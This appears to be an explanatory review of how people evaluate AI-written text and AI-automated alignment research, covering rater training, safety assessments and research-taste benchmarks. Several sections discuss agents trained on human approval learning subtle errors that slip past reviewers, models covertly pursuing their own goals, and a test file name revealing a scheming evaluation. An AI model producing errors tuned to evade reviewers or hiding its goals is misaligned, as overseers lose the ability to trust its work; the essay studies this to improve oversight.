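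AI models also repeat themselves from one article to the next. In the study by Russell and colleagues, at least 63% of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. A reader who learns a few such patterns can look for them in other articles. The errors in scientific papers are more varied, and learning to spot biased randomisation does not help much with finding an incorrect proof. Even with perfect feedback, peer reviewers would probably learn more slowly than readers of AI-written text.

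#### Did frequent users learn the skill or already have it?

Russell and colleagues found their five experts partly by luck. One of the first five freelancers they tested was nearly perfect at identifying AI-written text and edited such text every day. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. Choosing people for their experience worked, but nobody had tested them before they began using AI, so these editors and copywriters may have been unusually attentive readers all along. Milička and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with higher nonverbal intelligence were better at telling AI text from human text.

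However, much of what the experts knew must have come from experience. They recognised words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models. The non-experts believed that models make more, and took any unusual word as a sign of AI. No one could have known which view of grammar was right from general skill with language alone. Milička and colleagues also describe a study in which experienced teachers were only slightly better than novices at recognising AI-written essays, and only when the essays were good.

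The Czech trial provides the stronger evidence that people can learn the skill, because it assigned feedback at random. However, its participants who used AI more often were no more accurate, which seems to conflict with the American result. The results probably differ because the two studies asked about different kinds of experience. The Czech participants reported how often they used language models for any purpose, and someone can ask a chatbot questions every day without paying attention to its prose. Unlike the American passages, the Czech ones were also short and in a language that most AI users don't read.

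Most plausibly, frequent users learned the skill, but some people learn it faster or are more likely to take up work that teaches it. To separate the effect of practice from these differences between people, researchers could assign people with no such experience to edit AI-written text for several months and compare them with others who edit human writing. They would also need to retest people when new models appear, because the failure on o1-Pro shows that what people learn can go out of date.

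### From recognising AI text to judging it

An evaluator who knows whether a person or an AI wrote a text still does not know whether it is true. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their annotators did not seem to rely on it. An article can be true or false whether it reads like AI prose or the work of a good journalist. In most oversight work, the evaluator already knows that an AI wrote the answer, so skill at recognising AI text is of little direct use.

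The trials are relevant mainly because they show how people learn to evaluate. An oversight team could give new raters a series of AI answers, some with planted errors, and reveal each error right after the rater judges the answer. The series should also include sound answers, so that raters do not just learn to reject more. It is unknown whether this practice would help raters find errors that nobody planted.

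A limited search of recent preprints found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned raters to training for AI oversight. Among the closest experiments, *Confirmation bias* instead varied the procedure and the pay, and *Human AI complementarity* varied the AI assistance. In the second, the researchers spread people from their earlier experiment evenly across the groups so that experience would not distort the comparison.

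Cost does not explain the gap. A trial with about 90 raters in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain from training, if each rater answered 48 questions and scores varied as much as they did among the people who worked without AI in Recchia and colleagues' study. At $15 an hour, the raters' answers would cost about $11,000 if each question took five minutes, or $43,000 if each took 20, plus the cost of the training. The researchers would also need questions with reliable answers and a second test some months later to see whether the gain lasted.

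## Judging AI safety research, where outcomes rarely show who was right

Training evaluators with planted errors requires someone who knows where the errors are, and in AI safety research often nobody does. A team may publish experiments suggesting that a new model will behave well in use, but the direct way to find out is to release the model, and by then a mistake may have done serious harm. AI agents, including the nine that Anthropic set to work on weak-to-strong training, also do a growing share of this research, so people have more of it to judge.

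*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan for automating alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of AI agents would study the safety of the next, and people would combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, developers would release the model, which would then help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

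### Fuzzy tasks and the errors that survive review

Using a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a range from crisp, such as proving a theorem, to fuzzy, such as deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus at once, though hardly anyone could define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people tend to judge wrongly.

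Safety research requires many judgment calls because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. Instead they measure substitutes, such as how often a model lies in a test. Someone then has to decide how far the result applies to a more capable model in a different setting.

Other sciences have made bad judgements of this kind and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Physicists had decades to correct this error, but a developer who releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment may not get another chance.

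Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain errors that are harder to find than those in human work, mainly because developers train the agents on human approval. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers. Of these, 180 contain an ordinary error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. If reviewers pass all the sound papers, they reject 164 papers and let through 36 flawed ones, half of them with subtle errors.

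Developers then train the agents on those verdicts, and the next 1,000 papers contain 20 ordinary errors but 100 subtle ones. Reviewers now reject 28 papers and let through 92 flawed ones. The agents make fewer mistakes overall and the rejection rate has fallen from 16% to 3%, so the developer would probably conclude the training had worked. These numbers are invented, and in practice training might reduce both kinds of error. But the developer could not tell which had happened from the reviewers' verdicts alone.

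Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper is sound when judged individually. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

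Suppose an assessor first thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each paper reports one test, which a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 45% of the time, so each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case an unsafe model passes the tests as often as a safe one. An unsafe model's chance of passing all ten, as a fraction of a safe model's, is then

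0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101.

The probability that the model is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%, roughly ninety times the first estimate. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Evidence | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ten passes, treated as independent | 0.1% |
| Ten passes, with a 10% chance that the shared theory is false | 9.2% |
| Twenty passes, with the same 10% chance | 9.1% |
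| The ten passes, plus one on a test that doesn't rely on the theory | 4.8% |
| Any number of passes, if the theory is known to be false | 50% |

Ten more papers of the same kind hardly change the estimate, while a single paper that doesn't depend on the theory nearly halves it. Reviewers who accept the theory would have no reason to object to any of the ten. The assessment needs someone who notices what the papers have in common, and a reviewer good at finding mistakes within a paper may not be good at that.

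Shared assumptions are harder to find in a real body of research than in this example. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, reviewers share biases, and whole fields use the same methods. Developers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement would improve with selection and training of judges, structured discussion, and tools that point reviewers to the most important decisions. They expect all this to be insufficient because "human judgement is fundamentally limited", but they don't measure how much selection or training would help. They also doubt that debate would solve the problem. Debate can break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those would still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one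 model is to another.

### Is it easier to evaluate research than to produce it?

Some researchers think that only people with expertise can recognise it in others, which would make good evaluators very hard to hire. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues for this in *What Money Cannot Buy*, using an example from 1774. That year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, and Louis XV of France died of smallpox. Louis could have offered a fortune for protection, but Wentworth thinks the king could not have told Jesty from the many quacks who would have come forward, and his doctors would probably have warned him against the farmer.

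Before he fell ill, the king could also have paid for a trial of each proposed remedy and compared how many people caught smallpox in the next outbreak. That takes patience and honest record-keeping but little medical knowledge. Organisers of forecasting tournaments found good forecasters in the same way, by scoring them. Wentworth himself recommends running trials, and he accepts that choosing between supposed experts is often easier than working out the answer alone. His argument is therefore strongest where outcomes come too late to help, as they may in safety research.

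In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth applies the argument to AI. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and reports, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. But this model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer has nothing to do with the plan. Nobody knows anything has gone wrong, so nobody tries to fix it.

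Today's chatbots are better at answering questions than the model in this example, but a team can still run the wrong check and be reassured by it. Wentworth proposes that the people in charge learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial knowledge to help, because each improvement makes mistakes somewhat less likely. His view differs from Irving and Askell's threshold model, in which an oversight method can make weak judges worse.

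#### The case for evaluation

Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, took the opposite view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and added, "It's true for alignment research as well." In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a large program written by an AI system. People are bad at finding bugs in one, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can check much more easily whether it is real.

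Shao and colleagues noticed the same thing when experts marked mathematical proofs. But this kind of help is more useful for rejecting bad work than for approving good work, because one confirmed flaw is enough to reject a paper, while approving it means believing that no serious flaw remains. If the second model makes the same assumptions as the first, it may miss the flaw that matters.

Paul Christiano holds a similar view to Leike's. Wentworth's best guess, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is that he and Christiano disagree mostly because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. The usual slogan, "verification is easier than generation", is a weaker claim, since someone can accept it and still think that checking a safety argument is extremely hard.

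A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests the intuition that checking is easy comes from NP, a class of problems in computer science. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is quick to check and slow to produce. But computer scientists define NP as the problems whose solutions are quick to check, so examples from it can't show that checking is easy in general.

A review posted under Wentworth's 2023 post makes a better argument for Leike's side. If people could not recognise good ideas more easily than they invent them, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and public argument would rarely favour the truth. The reviewer doubts the world is like that. However, scientists may take years to accept a new idea, during which many groups test it, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model may have only weeks.

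Both sides could be right about the comparison and still disagree about what is practical. Suppose a safety paper takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check properly. Checking takes a tenth of the time, but a batch as large as OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would still occupy about 45 full-time reviewers for a year. Leike has since been more cautious, telling Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman yet.

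### Kinds of research that are easier to evaluate

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, avoids a single answer by comparing kinds of research:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check any mathematics | Studying how training in one setting affects behaviour in another |
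| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding which dangers to plan for |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science, because physicists and biologists have a good record of reaching agreement. That record is much weaker in philosophy and futurism, where people can argue for decades without an experiment to settle the question. He therefore suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. He also aims only for AI researchers as good as the best human ones, whose work would be easier to evaluate than a superhuman system's.

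The ten papers show a difficulty with this plan, because each could be good normal science while the theory they share and the step of combining them are conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but he hopes that the first automated researchers will not require major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because they see judgement calls throughout the experimental work too. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

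Carlsmith also points out that researchers who evaluate a colleague's paper usually know the author was trying to get the right answer, and they rely on this as well as on the paper itself. They have less evidence that an AI system was trying to get it right, so its work may need closer reading even when it is just as good. He notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants AI research "at the level of top experts" must first decide which experts to ask.

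### How far safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The calculation that put GDPval's professionals at 82% accuracy implies about 62% for each of these researchers. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of 11 such researchers would be right about 80% of the time.

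After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly, to 49%. Discussion may have helped the researchers recognise when they had good reason to be confident, but 65 comparisons are too few to be sure. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a large difference in scores for their final test of 92 pairs, and estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of those.

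Baig and colleagues also used recordings of the discussions, which a language model sorted by cause, to find out why researchers disagreed:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty or feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
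| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question set | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Careful reading, clearer writing and a literature search might remove about a third of these disagreements. Better evaluation skills would not settle the 21% that come from different priorities. Researchers could settle some of the 23% by carrying out the proposals, but nobody did, so *TASTE* measures whether researchers agree, not who was right.

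The best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. A reader of the announcement objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not, and that without discussion the researchers hardly did better than chance. The objection is fair, so the result is weak evidence that the models have worse judgement than people.

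#### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Researchers agree much more when they judge arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of critiques of positions on AI safety, ethics and other subjects that have no answer key. One position is an attempt to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry her. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 out of 1, but the three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what the aunt believes. The raters gave at least 0.95 to a critique of the second premise, because it is a moral claim to say that all her moral beliefs are true.

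Four to six people rated 52 critiques separately, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards they were within 0.07, while GPT-5's ratings were 0.17 away. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters largely agreed on how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

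Some of this agreement may come from colleagues adopting one another's opinions, although they were told to change a rating only for a reason about the argument. A group with more varied views might also agree less. Still, the result suggests that a developer should ask evaluators whether a particular objection succeeds before asking them whether a model is safe.

The dataset also depends heavily on one person. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had grown to 1,461 arguments by August 2026, and that Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of them. At 5 to 15 minutes each, the usual time for short texts, her ratings would have taken about 120 to 360 hours. One expert can therefore supply enough labels for a benchmark, but any mistake she makes consistently becomes part of the answer key. Inconsistent ratings also lower the highest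 score a model can be expected to reach. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgement would score about 85 out of 100.

### Research taste and TasteVal

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TastyBench* explains that taste matters for AI progress because a researcher with good taste learns more from the same amount of computing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments, using eight AI development tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

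The person or model being tested described each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same for everyone, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The standard for each task was the best expert attempt.

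If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours when the expert took 40, it is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone made almost no difference. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. So on research of this kind, a model already designs experiments better than good human researchers, and much more cheaply.

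Jaffe and Sherburn, however, chose problems with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. They also set the problems themselves, so the test leaves out the choice of what to study. To see how much the score helped, they hid it on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

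Even the harder version had a score, which Jaffe and Sherburn used to grade the work afterwards. Nobody has a score like that for whether a body of research shows that a future model is safe.

The transcripts also showed a weakness in how models interpret results. The people who made the strongest human attempts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. A reliable final score limits the damage from such mistakes, but in a safety study they could end up in the conclusion.

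Claude Opus 5's results show that skill at one kind of judgement implies little about skill at another. When it could see its score, it roughly matched the best experts on those four *TasteVal* tasks, and in August 2026 it had the highest result on Cooper and colleagues' index of conceptual reasoning. But it was close to chance at predicting which proposals safety researchers would prefer. The researchers' inconsistency may explain some of that. Even so, a developer should not rely on a model to choose research directions just because it runs experiments well.

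### Whether research judgement can be taught

Wentworth advises anyone who wants to recognise good work to practise the skill first-hand. This is slow in research, because a project can take months and the researcher learns only whether one idea worked, and nothing from the proposals that nobody chose.

People could practice much faster on finished experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn collected 1,173 experiments from their tests and asked models to predict each one's score from its description and the earlier results. The best models' accuracy is now about halfway between that of simply guessing that the score will stay the same and the limit set by random variation. People could do the same exercise and see the answer after each prediction. A trainee could make and check 15 predictions in a day, about as many as the Good Judgment Project needed to start telling good forecasters from weak ones.

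It is unclear whether this practice would improve judgement on fuzzy questions. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same doubt about training AI systems. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may understand those tests very well, but its predictions won't show whether the tests measure honesty. A human trainee would have the same problem.

Mentoring might teach what such exercises leave out. Some of the researchers in *TASTE* came from MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering AI safety research. But Baig and colleagues did not compare them with people without that training, so the results don't show what a fellowship adds. Agreement between mentors and trainees would be poor evidence that mentoring works. Many of the disagreements in *TASTE* came from different expectations about which techniques would succeed, and a trainee may adopt the mentor's expectations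 even if they are wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents and teams of non-experts on research problems that people have since solved. A fellowship could use the same material to test its trainees. It could offer places to a random selection of qualified applicants, show all the applicants the plans for finished projects whose results they hadn't seen, and ask which would succeed and what the results would imply. Repeating the test with new projects after several months would show whether those given mentors had improved more than the rest. The test would need projects with clear results, so it would cover normal science much better than the conceptual questions on which researchers disagree most.
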